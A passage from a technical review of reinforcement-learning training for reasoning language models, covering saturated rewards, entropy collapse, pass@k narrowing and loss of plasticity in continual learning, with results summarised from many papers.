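Yang and colleagues' best-performing method replaces two of the eight rollouts with wrong solutions. The trainer gets these by adding an instruction to solve the problem like a student who has one subtle, plausible misconception, without mentioning the misconception.

They also tested two other sources of wrong answers. One kept a correct solution and changed only its final answer. The other gave the model the beginning of a solution and had it continue toward a chosen wrong answer. These are the averages over the eight benchmarks:

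| Method, using only solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 35.8% |
| GRPO | 28.9% | 38.7% |
| Mixed-CUTS | 30.9% | 36.8% |
| Correct solution with a wrong final answer | 27.7% | 33.4% |
| Solution continued toward a wrong answer | 30.3% | 37.3% |
| Complete wrong solution | 31.5% | 41.2% |

All three kinds of wrong answer make the rewards vary, so the difference must come from their content. Changing only the final answer makes the trainer penalize correct reasoning. On the divisor problem, the trainer would discourage factoring 360 and adding one to each exponent because the final answer was changed to 25.

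*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that ordinary failures are informative. A 7-billion-parameter model trained using only the updates from its wrong answers scored 54.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 49.2% using only the updates from right answers and 54.4% using both.

In Yang and colleagues' method, the model writes wrong solutions on request, and it might never make those mistakes otherwise. The gain may therefore come from a useful new contrast rather than from correcting the model's own habits. Failure prefixes come from mistakes the model really made, but the two experiments used different models, so they can't show whether models learn more from requested mistakes or real ones.

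Training on these supposedly solved problems with plain GRPO also raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME, from 13.1% to 27.4%. Eight correct rollouts don't show that a model always solves a problem, so some of the problems probably still produced occasional failures during training.

Mixed-CUTS did much worse in Yang and colleagues' experiment than in its original one, bringing Qwen3-4B to only 10.7% on the 2025 AIME. Yang and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, while Liang and colleagues had allowed this model 12,000. The tighter limit could badly hurt a method that encourages longer reasoning, so the original gain may depend on settings that have little to do with saturation.

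### Ranking correct answers by a second criterion

Another way to restore a signal is to reward some correct answers more than others. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when every answer in a group is correct, it inflates even a tiny second reward, as it does a KL penalty subtracted from the reward. A bonus of at most 0.01 for short answers therefore produces the same advantages as one 50 times larger.

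Mu and colleagues used length as the second criterion for problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model usually solved. Its responses became 26% shorter on average, at nearly the same accuracy. This was partly because they chose as the final model the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those that had lost no more than one point on a validation set.

Training with the length reward and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 87.3% to 83.6%. With the same limit but no length reward, accuracy was 87.6%. This second criterion taught the model to be brief but made it less accurate. It could also reduce the variety of solutions. On the divisor problem, factoring takes fewer words than listing all 24 divisors, so a length reward would discourage listing even though it gives the right answer.

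Yang and colleagues tried three other criteria on their solved problems. Using scores from a learned reward model raised the average from 38.7% to 40.2% on Qwen3-4B and from 28.9% to 29.6% on Qwen3-1.7B. Using another model's ratings of the reasoning helped the smaller model but not the larger one. Rewarding solutions for differing from the rest of the group left both models scoring slightly lower than before training.

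### How fair the comparisons are

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, trained on mathematics, and many of the results rest on single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated their main comparison three times on Qwen3-1.7B, where complete wrong solutions averaged 32.0% and GRPO 29.4%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4. They did not report repeated runs for Qwen3-4B. All the versions of zero-padding on that model are compared with the same GRPO baseline, so an unusually good baseline run would make them all look worse.

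Few of the comparisons give each method the same total computation. Kim and colleagues sampled about 5.3 billion extra tokens to find rare failures and choose where to cut them, although they estimate that shortcuts could reduce this to 0.75 billion. Ordinary training on the solved problems did not get this extra computation. The medium-difficulty problems also needed some, because the researchers had to sample answers to find problems the model solved about half the time.

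Kim and colleagues also point out that a small model like theirs still has plenty of unsolved problems to train on. Their method would matter most for the strongest models, but they have not tested it on those. Suitable new problems for such models are much harder to find, unless a program can generate them at the right level.

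## Measurements during training: falling entropy and stalled exploration

In most RLVR runs, policy entropy drops sharply near the start of training unless the trainer does something to prevent it. Entropy collapses even in runs that discard every saturated group, so saturation can't be the only explanation, although a policy that always succeeds gains nothing by trying something else.

### How an update changes entropy

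Suppose a policy starts the divisor problem by factoring 360 with probability 90% and by listing divisors with probability 10%. Its entropy over that choice is 0.325. An update that raises factoring to 92% lowers entropy to 0.279, while one that raises listing to 12% increases it to 0.367. Rewarding the likely choice therefore lowers entropy, rewarding the rare one raises it, and penalties do the reverse.

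Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the general rule. When the logits of a softmax policy change by small amounts Δz, each probability changes according to how far its logit moved compared with the average:

$$\Delta\pi_i \approx \pi_i\,(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z})$$

Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

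$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln \pi,\ \Delta z)$$

where the policy's own probabilities weight the average and the covariance. If the logits of likelier choices rise more, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Under the plain policy gradient, a choice's logit changes by the learning rate η times its probability times its advantage, so

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln \pi,\ \pi A)$$

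Entropy can rise before it falls. In the earlier example with the primes 23 and 29, the most likely answer at the start is 27, which is wrong. The first updates penalize it, and entropy rises slightly from 0.94. Entropy starts to fall soon after 23 becomes the most likely answer, and reaches about 0.2 when the success rate reaches 99%. Similarly, Cui and colleagues measured a larger covariance on easy problems, where the model's most likely answer is usually right, than on hard ones.

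Rewarding a choice lowers entropy only if the choice is already likely enough, and that threshold depends on the policy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an approximation in which the threshold is a probability of e^(−H), where H is the policy's entropy. For the policy that factors nine times in ten, the threshold is 72%.

If every rollout succeeds, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. The covariance is then also zero, so the reward no longer changes entropy. Full saturation therefore stops this kind of entropy loss rather than causing it.

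### Collapse without saturated groups

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Over runs of 2,400 updates, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 updates. More than 93% of each came in the first 800.

They found that a simple curve relates validation performance R to entropy H:

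$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. As entropy falls to zero, performance approaches a ceiling of b − a. With Qwen2.5 models, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted performance over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. GRPO and two other training algorithms produced the same curve.

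The close fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gains or that running out of entropy ends them, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often lie on a smooth curve when plotted against each other. Cui and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be universal, since other teams saw different entropy patterns with different starting models or off-policy data.

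The trainer drew eight responses to each prompt and discarded every prompt whose responses were all correct or all wrong. Entropy still collapsed, even though no updates came from fully saturated groups.

Saturation and entropy collapse are therefore separate processes, though each can worsen the other. A policy with little entropy produces similar attempts, so the attempts in a group more often all succeed or all fail. In the other direction, an occasional failure on a nearly mastered problem still causes an update. If the covariance is largest on easy problems, such updates may lower entropy more than those from harder problems.

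### Accuracy without a loss of entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered, then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy kept rising. This model scored 34.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 31.4% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. The difference averaged only 0.4 points across five mathematics benchmarks, but the ordinary GRPO model's entropy had fallen to 0.018, while this model's was 0.31.

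This contradicts the idea that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy, but not the curve itself, which describes runs where no one tried to control entropy.

Entropy is also a poor guide to accuracy. Jin and colleagues report rank correlations between the two that range from −0.15 to +0.42 on the mathematics benchmarks. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the correlation was −0.89, so models with lower entropy tended to do better. Entropy correlated more strongly with pass@64 on some benchmarks, at about +0.46 on MATH-500 and +0.57 on Minerva.

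*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, November 2026) compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. It still scored 71.0% on MATH-500 with the larger model, close to GRPO's 71.8%. Accuracy alone missed most of the damage, because GTPO's pass@64 was only 89.6%, compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% before training.

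Yu and colleagues also found that failed attempts tend to have higher entropy per token than successful ones. On questions where a model produced enough of both, the estimated ratio was above one for all 12 trained models, and clearly so for ten. This matters because the figure that trainers log is an average over both kinds of attempt:

$$H = p\,H_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{failure}}$$

Suppose entropy per token is 0.2 in successful attempts and 0.4 in failed ones. If the success rate rises from 50% to 90%, average entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.22, even if both kinds of attempt stay as varied as before. Some of the decline in a training log may therefore come from failures becoming rarer. *What Broke & Why* likewise describes some low-entropy runs as productive and recommends reading entropy together with validation results.

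### Methods that hold entropy up

The most common method changes clipping, which keeps the policy from moving too far when a GRPO trainer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, as it often does. Trainers typically stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the batch was drawn, and stop penalizing it once its probability has fallen by 20%. A token that starts at 1% reaches the upper limit at about 1.2%, while a token that starts at 90% can never reach it, because the limit would be 108%. The upper limit therefore mostly restricts rare tokens, whose reinforcement would raise entropy.

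*DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28%, a change known as clip-higher. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this left entropy at 0.54 instead of 0.018. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

Clipping is not the root cause of entropy collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. Entropy still fell sharply from about 0.25 in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero.

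Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65 on their measure, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their first method, Clip-Cov, leaves a small random selection of the high-scoring tokens out of the update. The second, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to the highest-scoring tokens. After entropy leveled off under ordinary GRPO, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high.

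An ordinary entropy bonus worked less well in these experiments. A coefficient of 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other settings. A KL penalty toward the reference model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

Five comparisons from four papers show how much the newer methods change average accuracy, in percentage points relative to GRPO:

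| Method | Cui and colleagues, 7B | Cui and colleagues, 32B | Jin and colleagues, 7B | Xu and colleagues, 7B | Yu and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | +0.2 | +1.4 | −1.0 | +4.3 | not tested alone |
| Clip-Cov | +1.8 | +4.5 | 0.0 | +5.2 | −3.1 |
| KL-Cov | +2.0 | +6.4 | −1.5 | +5.0 | +4.0 |

The disagreement is striking because Jin's and Xu's teams used the same model and training dataset. But the comparisons differ in benchmarks and training settings, and some scores are noisy. KL-Cov's four-point lead in the last column comes from a handful of extra correct answers on small tests. On MATH-500, the largest benchmark in that average, KL-Cov scored 3.2 points below GRPO.

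Xu and colleagues' results also suggest a different reason for the large gains in their column. GRPO with one update per batch scored 4.6 points higher than their ordinary GRPO and nearly matched Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, even though its entropy collapsed. Their ordinary GRPO may therefore have been a weak baseline for reasons unrelated to entropy, such as making eight updates from each batch. The single-update version also used a higher learning rate, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference.

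Their own method, OPEFO, keeps the single update but strengthens the parts that raise entropy and weakens those that lower it, until the two roughly balance. It scored another 2.3 points higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.8 on Qwen3-4B. This is better evidence that preserving entropy helps, because both versions made one update per batch. But for every method, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

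Jin and colleagues tested the cause of the collapse more directly by removing one side of the learning signal. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. Entropy therefore falls mainly because training reinforces successful attempts, as one would expect if the policy mostly samples tokens it already favors.

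Ordinary GRPO averaged 45.0% accuracy, while the positive-only model scored 42.3% and the negative-only model 42.7%. Adjusting the weight on positive advantages to keep entropy near 0.2 did slightly better than GRPO, at 45.7%.

It is also unclear how much Clip-Cov gains by choosing tokens carefully. Jin and colleagues dropped a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages and got an average accuracy of 44.9%, compared with 45.0% for Clip-Cov. Hao and colleagues found that the covariance scores used to choose the tokens had almost no correlation with the actual changes in token entropy. The exact formula did much better when Yu and colleagues used it to predict whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints, getting 42 of 44 cases right. Clip-Cov's scores are less accurate because they approximate this formula by comparing each token with the whole batch instead of with the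 alternatives at that point in the text.

Clip-Cov can't prevent every failure either. In Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run, MATH-500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses ran to the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every attempt then failed, so most groups had no reward variance and the model had almost no signal to help it recover.

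### When the original model catches up

Entropy measures how varied the next word is, which is only indirect evidence about exploration. Pass@k is a somewhat more direct measure.

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models across several model families, training algorithms and kinds of task. The trained models usually did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues argued from this that current RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions that its base model could already reach.

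Even on the training set, pass@256 declined steadily during one run while pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Drawing 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to its starting point, but adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) examined which problems models get better or worse at solving during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average pass@256 on four benchmarks fell below the original model's after about 300 steps, while pass@1 kept rising. Performance improved mostly on problems where the original model already gave correct solutions a high probability, and the problems where it declined were ones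 the original model had been unlikely to solve.

They attribute this to interference between problems, in which learning to solve one makes correct solutions to another less likely. To measure this, they saved correct solutions from the original model and tracked their probability during training. This probability fell, and larger falls correlated with larger drops in pass@128.

A weakness of this measurement is that a saved solution can become less likely just because the model now produces a different correct one more often. The example from the Minerva benchmark is more convincing. Qwen2.5-Math sometimes solves problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and the model gradually switched to it everywhere, even though code had been more accurate on Minerva.

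One proposed remedy, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's most likely response is wrong. It also penalizes the model for giving low probability to the original model's responses. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@256 on Minerva was 66.9% before training, 60.7% after GRPO and 71.7% after SELF, while SELF's pass@1 was slightly higher than GRPO's. Because SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, these scores can't show how much each contributed.

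### Leaving out the solved problems

Chen and colleagues separated the effect of mastered problems by leaving them out of the updates. They used a trainer that, unlike GRPO, still learns from groups in which every attempt succeeds:

| Problems left out of updates | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
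| Solved in all eight attempts | 36.5% | 77.6% | 32.6% | 80.2% |
| Solved in at least six of eight | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Original model, no training | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |

Leaving out the solved problems recovered most of the lost pass@256 but lowered pass@1 somewhat. This is direct evidence that training on saturated problems can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but it applies only to training methods that keep updating on saturated problems. GRPO, which ignores groups where every answer is correct, still lowered pass@256 on MATH-500 from 96.2% to 93.0% in the same paper.

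Chen and colleagues make the broader claim that one success in eight attempts is enough to count a problem as solved for pass@256. If the true success rate is 1/8, pass@256 is almost exactly 100%. But a single success can be lucky. A model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem has about a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%, so further training on that problem could still help.

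They also trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. They conclude that RLVR can expand what a model is able to solve, and that training on easier problems hides this. But every rollout in those groups was wrong, so the trainer could only penalize. Jin and colleagues showed that training on penalties alone keeps entropy high whichever problems it uses, so the gain may come from the penalties rather than the choice of problems.

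### Whether training only sharpens the original model

Some trained models keep their lead over their base models as k grows. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed well ahead up to k = 16, although the gap narrowed for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Sixteen attempts may be too few to see a reversal. In Chen and colleagues' results, the GRPO model fell behind at k = 8 on MATH-500 but only at k = 16 on the 2025 AIME.

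Jin and colleagues measured pass@k up to k = 64 and found that GRPO raised average pass@64 on the mathematics benchmarks from 68.4% to 71.3%. On the 2025 AIME, the number of problems solved rose from 10 to 17 out of 30, but pass@64 fell on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and Minerva. The higher average is not clear evidence of expansion, because it depends on the seven additional AIME problems.

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct test by following individual problems. The original model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the 976 held-out problems. After 20 passes through the training data, the trained model solved 38 of those 265 at least once, but it failed all 256 attempts on 152 problems that the original model had solved.

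Some of these changes are luck. If a problem's success rate stays the same and the two sets of 256 attempts contain one success between them, that success is equally likely to fall in either set. Five successes would all fall in the later set only about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had at least five successes, and with so many problems, chance could explain those 3. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five successes before training, so the losses are much better established than the gains.

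The results support Yue and colleagues' view that these training runs mainly make the model more reliable at what it can already do, but not the stronger claim that training can do nothing else. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of showing no successes in 256 attempts, so a model that fails every attempt may just need more tries. For the same reason, when a model solves a new problem after training, it is hard to prove that it couldn't have solved it before.

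A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Models don't guess that evenly, but a base model whose wrong answers vary more could still have an advantage over a trained model that keeps repeating the same one. Some of the apparent loss of ability after training may therefore come from making fewer lucky guesses.

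A high pass@k also doesn't show that a model is still exploring. A policy that solves every divisor problem by factoring the number would have a perfect pass@k with no variety in its approach. Yu and colleagues therefore grouped correct solutions by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which gives less weight to rarely used ones. For every trained model with a usable result, this number was between 84% and 99.9% of the original model's. Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but the comparison covers only six trained models at the smaller size and five at the larger, with one run for each.

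## Sequential-training experiments: whether a trained network can still learn new tasks

A network that has lost plasticity may still perform well on everything it learned before. Loss of plasticity therefore differs from forgetting, in which training on a new task damages performance on an old one. Suppose a model masters divisor problems and then starts learning French. If it learns French more slowly than a copy that skipped the divisor training, it has lost plasticity, even if it still counts divisors perfectly. It has forgotten only if it can no longer count them.

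To test whether a trained network can still learn, researchers train it on one task after another and measure how quickly it learns the latest one, since its score on an old task doesn't show this. Few of these experiments involve a saturated reward, so most of the evidence about easy reward is indirect.

### Two thousand image tasks

Psychologists noticed in the early 2000s that small networks learned new tasks less well after earlier training. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated the same effect in modern networks in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. They trained the network on 1,200 images for each pair, tested it on 200 new ones, and moved on to the next pair. Later pairs were no harder than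 earlier ones, so a drop in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the level a linear network, which has no hidden layers, can achieve. With smaller learning rates, accuracy rose at first but later fell.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) extended the work to reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk forward, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant walked well until the first change and did worse after each subsequent change.

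In another version of the experiment, friction stayed constant. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Because the task never changed, this is closer to a model that keeps training on a task it has learned. But the reward had not saturated, since walking faster would still have earned more. Getting worse at a familiar task is also different from being unable to learn a new one, although one underlying problem could cause both.

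Their remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets the hidden units that contribute least. It estimates a unit's usefulness by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. It then gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. With this method and a small penalty on large weights, the ant in the constant-friction version kept improving throughout the run.

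Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component in addition to gradient descent. Their image experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, because a plain penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well for the ant, whose weights became too small for it to commit to good behavior.

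### What changes inside the network

Three changes often accompany the loss. One is that units become inactive. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is also zero, so training can't adjust those weights to make the unit active again. Most of the units in the ant's network became inactive during the run.

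Another possible explanation for why networks lose the ability to learn new tasks is that their weights grow. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes a suggestion that this matters because the Adam optimizer limits the size of each step regardless of the weight's size. With steps of 0.001, it takes ten steps to change a weight of 0.1 by a tenth, but a thousand to change a weight of 10 by the same proportion.

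The network's *feature rank* can also shrink. Features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, and their rank is roughly the number of independent patterns they contain. If all 512 units in that layer rise and fall together, the rank is 1. The final layer can then only scale that one pattern, so it can't separate two inputs that give the pattern the same value.

These changes are good warning signs that a network is losing plasticity, but they don't explain well in general why this happens. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested feature rank, inactive units, weight size and the rank of the weight matrices. For each one, the researchers could construct some learning problems where it rose with plasticity and others where it fell as plasticity rose. They suspect the underlying cause is a change in the loss landscape, which is how the network's error responds to changes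 in its weights.

### When the target hardly varies

The closest link to easy reward comes from a case where reward was almost always absent. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that play Atari games by predicting how much reward each action will eventually bring. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to get past several obstacles before it earns any reward, so early in training its predictions should nearly all be zero.

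Feature rank fell in that game, and in some agents it collapsed. This makes sense because a network that only has to output zero doesn't need to distinguish between rooms. Rank stayed higher in Pong, where points are frequent. The collapse isn't always permanent. One agent's rank collapsed on a version of Pong with fewer rewards, and the agent solved the game only after its rank recovered.

The paper also analyzes a simplified network with a very large number of output heads, whose weights stay fixed. If each row of Φ holds the features of one state, then under one choice of scaling

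$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}(\Phi_0 - F) + F, \qquad F = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}R\,\varepsilon^{\top}$$

P holds the probabilities of moving between states, R holds the reward in each state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and ε is a random vector. If the reward is zero everywhere, F is zero and every feature shrinks to zero.

Lyle and colleagues don't work out the case of constant high reward, but their formula covers it. If every state earns the same reward c, the solution becomes

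$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\Phi_0 + \frac{c\,(1-e^{-(1-\gamma)t})}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf{1}\varepsilon^{\top}$$

The new term adds the same vector to every state's features, so the differences between those features shrink exactly as they do without reward. The features become identical instead of vanishing. In this model, a network that always succeeds therefore loses the ability to tell states apart, just as one that always fails does.

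That conclusion about high reward is an inference from the formula, and no experiment in the paper tests it. The simplified network also leaves out a lot, including nonlinear layers and learning in the output weights.

The result describes a network that keeps training to predict a constant, so whether it applies to language models depends on the training algorithm. GRPO doesn't train a value function, but PPO does. If the policy always succeeds and the trainer doesn't discount later rewards, the value function should predict 1 for every partial answer. Training it could then damage the policy's features too if the two share layers.

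*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) comes closer to testing high reward. The researchers assigned random target numbers to images of handwritten digits, added the same constant to every target, and trained networks to match the results. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets, even when the new targets averaged zero.

The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons. Networks tend to spread the constant across their weights instead of storing it in the bias, a single number that could shift the output on its own. The large errors at the start also produce large gradients, which can make the weights grow.

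Large targets could matter for game-playing agents, since an agent that earns 1 at every step with a discount factor of 0.99 has to predict a total of 100. They probably matter much less in RLVR, where the total reward for an answer is usually at most 1. The experiment varied the size of the targets but not their similarity, so it doesn't test the constant-reward formula.

### A mastered game followed by a new one

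A more direct test with language models points the other way. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, used copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, that had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a simple text game. The copies then had 64 more updates, each based on eight plays, under one of three conditions:

- Some copies earned a reward 90% of the time for "B, then A" and 10% of the time for any other answer.
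- Each of these had a twin that received the same rewards in the same order, whatever the twin answered.
- Other copies received no reward training on this game.

Every copy also trained on a second game, to keep the rest of the training equal. Each copy then learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens.

In the first set of runs, the copies with meaningful rewards gave the favored answer 98.6% of the time, so they earned a reward in about 89% of plays. In a later set that included all three conditions, the copies with meaningful rewards improved on the new game by 3.8 points more than the copies without reward training, so earning rewards this often didn't make them slower learners. The score was expected reward minus a small penalty for starting with B, and Schulz measured each copy's improvement from its own starting point.

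The twins were in a similar position to a model with a very lax grader, since they earned a reward in most plays no matter what they did. They improved by 0.6 points more than the copies without reward training, a difference small enough to be chance, so nearly unconditional reward did no measurable harm.

But the training was short, and the reward was not fully saturated. At a reward rate of 89%, about three in five batches of eight plays still contain at least one unrewarded play, so the trainer kept making reward-based updates. The new game was also very similar to the old one. Copies that practiced the same answers through supervised training, with no rewards, improved 3.35 points more than the copies without reward training. Most of the 3.8-point benefit may therefore have come from practicing the answers.

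### Which remedies work for PPO agents

In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) studied agents that learn from their own recent attempts, as most language models in RLVR do. In their main experiment, they used PPO to train an agent to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small mazes. Training had ten rounds, and between rounds they changed the mazes or scrambled the agent's view of them.

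In one version, each round gave the agent 100 new mazes of the same kind. In later rounds it did worse than an agent that started each round with fresh random weights, even though the earlier rounds should have been good preparation.

The agent stopped improving before the first round ended. Juliani and Ash also ran longer trials on a single set of mazes and saw no sign of the collapse seen in the simulated ant, so continuing to train at a plateau didn't ruin performance on the same task. They did not vary how long an agent trained at the plateau before the mazes changed, so it is unclear whether the extra training made new mazes harder to learn.

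They compared a range of remedies that had worked in other settings:

| Remedy | How it works | Result in the mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Soft shrink-and-perturb | Slightly shrinks every weight and adds a little noise after each update | Helped with every kind of change |
| Regenerative regularization | Penalizes distance from the starting weights | Helped with every kind of change |
| Layer normalization | Rescales the inputs to each layer's units | Restored learning on training mazes, but not reliably on new ones |
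| CReLU | Replaces ReLU with a version that always passes on some gradient | Failed when the agent's view was scrambled |
| Resetting the final layer | Gives it new random weights between rounds | Failed |
| Plasticity injection | Freezes the final layer and adds a fresh one beside it | Did worse than no remedy |

The most reliable methods keep weights close to their initial values, or to other values they could have started with. This fits the evidence on weight growth. Even within one set of experiments, though, the best warning sign differed between training mazes and new ones. In a statistical model that included several warning signs, weight size predicted performance on the training mazes but the number of inactive units did not. On new mazes, only the number of inactive units predicted performance.

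These methods would need changes for a language model, because pulling it toward random weights would erase what it learned from text. A trainer could pull it toward its pretrained weights instead. A KL penalty is similar, but it restrains the model's outputs, so the weights can still change in ways that don't affect those outputs.

### Language models trained on text

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its prediction error fell. They discarded the copy, so the main model never learned any Vietnamese.

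All eight models, which ranged from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. Across all sizes, the starting point roughly followed

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that represents individual tokens. A model ten times as large lasts about 6.7 times as long. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens, but that size is more than 20 times larger than any they tested.

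Learning other languages first made Vietnamese easier to learn, especially for the larger models. T, the start of the decline, marks when that benefit stopped growing, not when training had done net harm. The changes were also small. At its best, the 314-million-parameter model improved on its first-cycle result by a little over 1.5%.

The three smallest models showed the same pattern when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so it doesn't depend on abrupt changes of task. This makes the problem more relevant to long training on one kind of data. But predicting text always leaves some error to learn from, unlike a pass/fail reward that the model always earns.

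Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, studied fine-tuning, where there is far less new training. They trained a 500-million-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, then programming, then general questions, with 20 passes through each dataset. Later tasks became only slightly harder to learn, and the problem was barely visible in the training loss. Compared with models that learned the later tasks directly, policy entropy changed much more than the loss did.

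The effect was clearer after about 100 million tokens of biomedical text. The longer a model had trained on this text, the more slowly it learned the three other tasks, but its ability to learn more biomedical text did not decline in the same way.

Ren and colleagues traced part of this to the readout, the final layer that turns the model's internal features into a score for each token. When the model makes an error, the correction has to pass through the readout to reach the earlier layers. If g is the error in the predicted probabilities and w the readout's weights, the share that gets through is

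$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|w^{\top}g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}\right]$$

R fell for the three other tasks during the biomedical training but did not decline steadily for biomedical text. Restoring the original readout before the new training recovered some of the lost speed and helped most where R had fallen furthest.

This is a plausible mechanism, but the experiment doesn't cleanly separate lost plasticity from forgetting. The original model already had a good deal of knowledge of mathematics and programming. If biomedical training erased some of it, the model would start the new tasks with a higher error and accumulate more error during training, even if it could learn as fast as before. The original readout might also bring back some old knowledge along with the ability to learn. Vietnamese is a cleaner test because the models in that experiment had not trained on it.

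### Mathematics first or chat first

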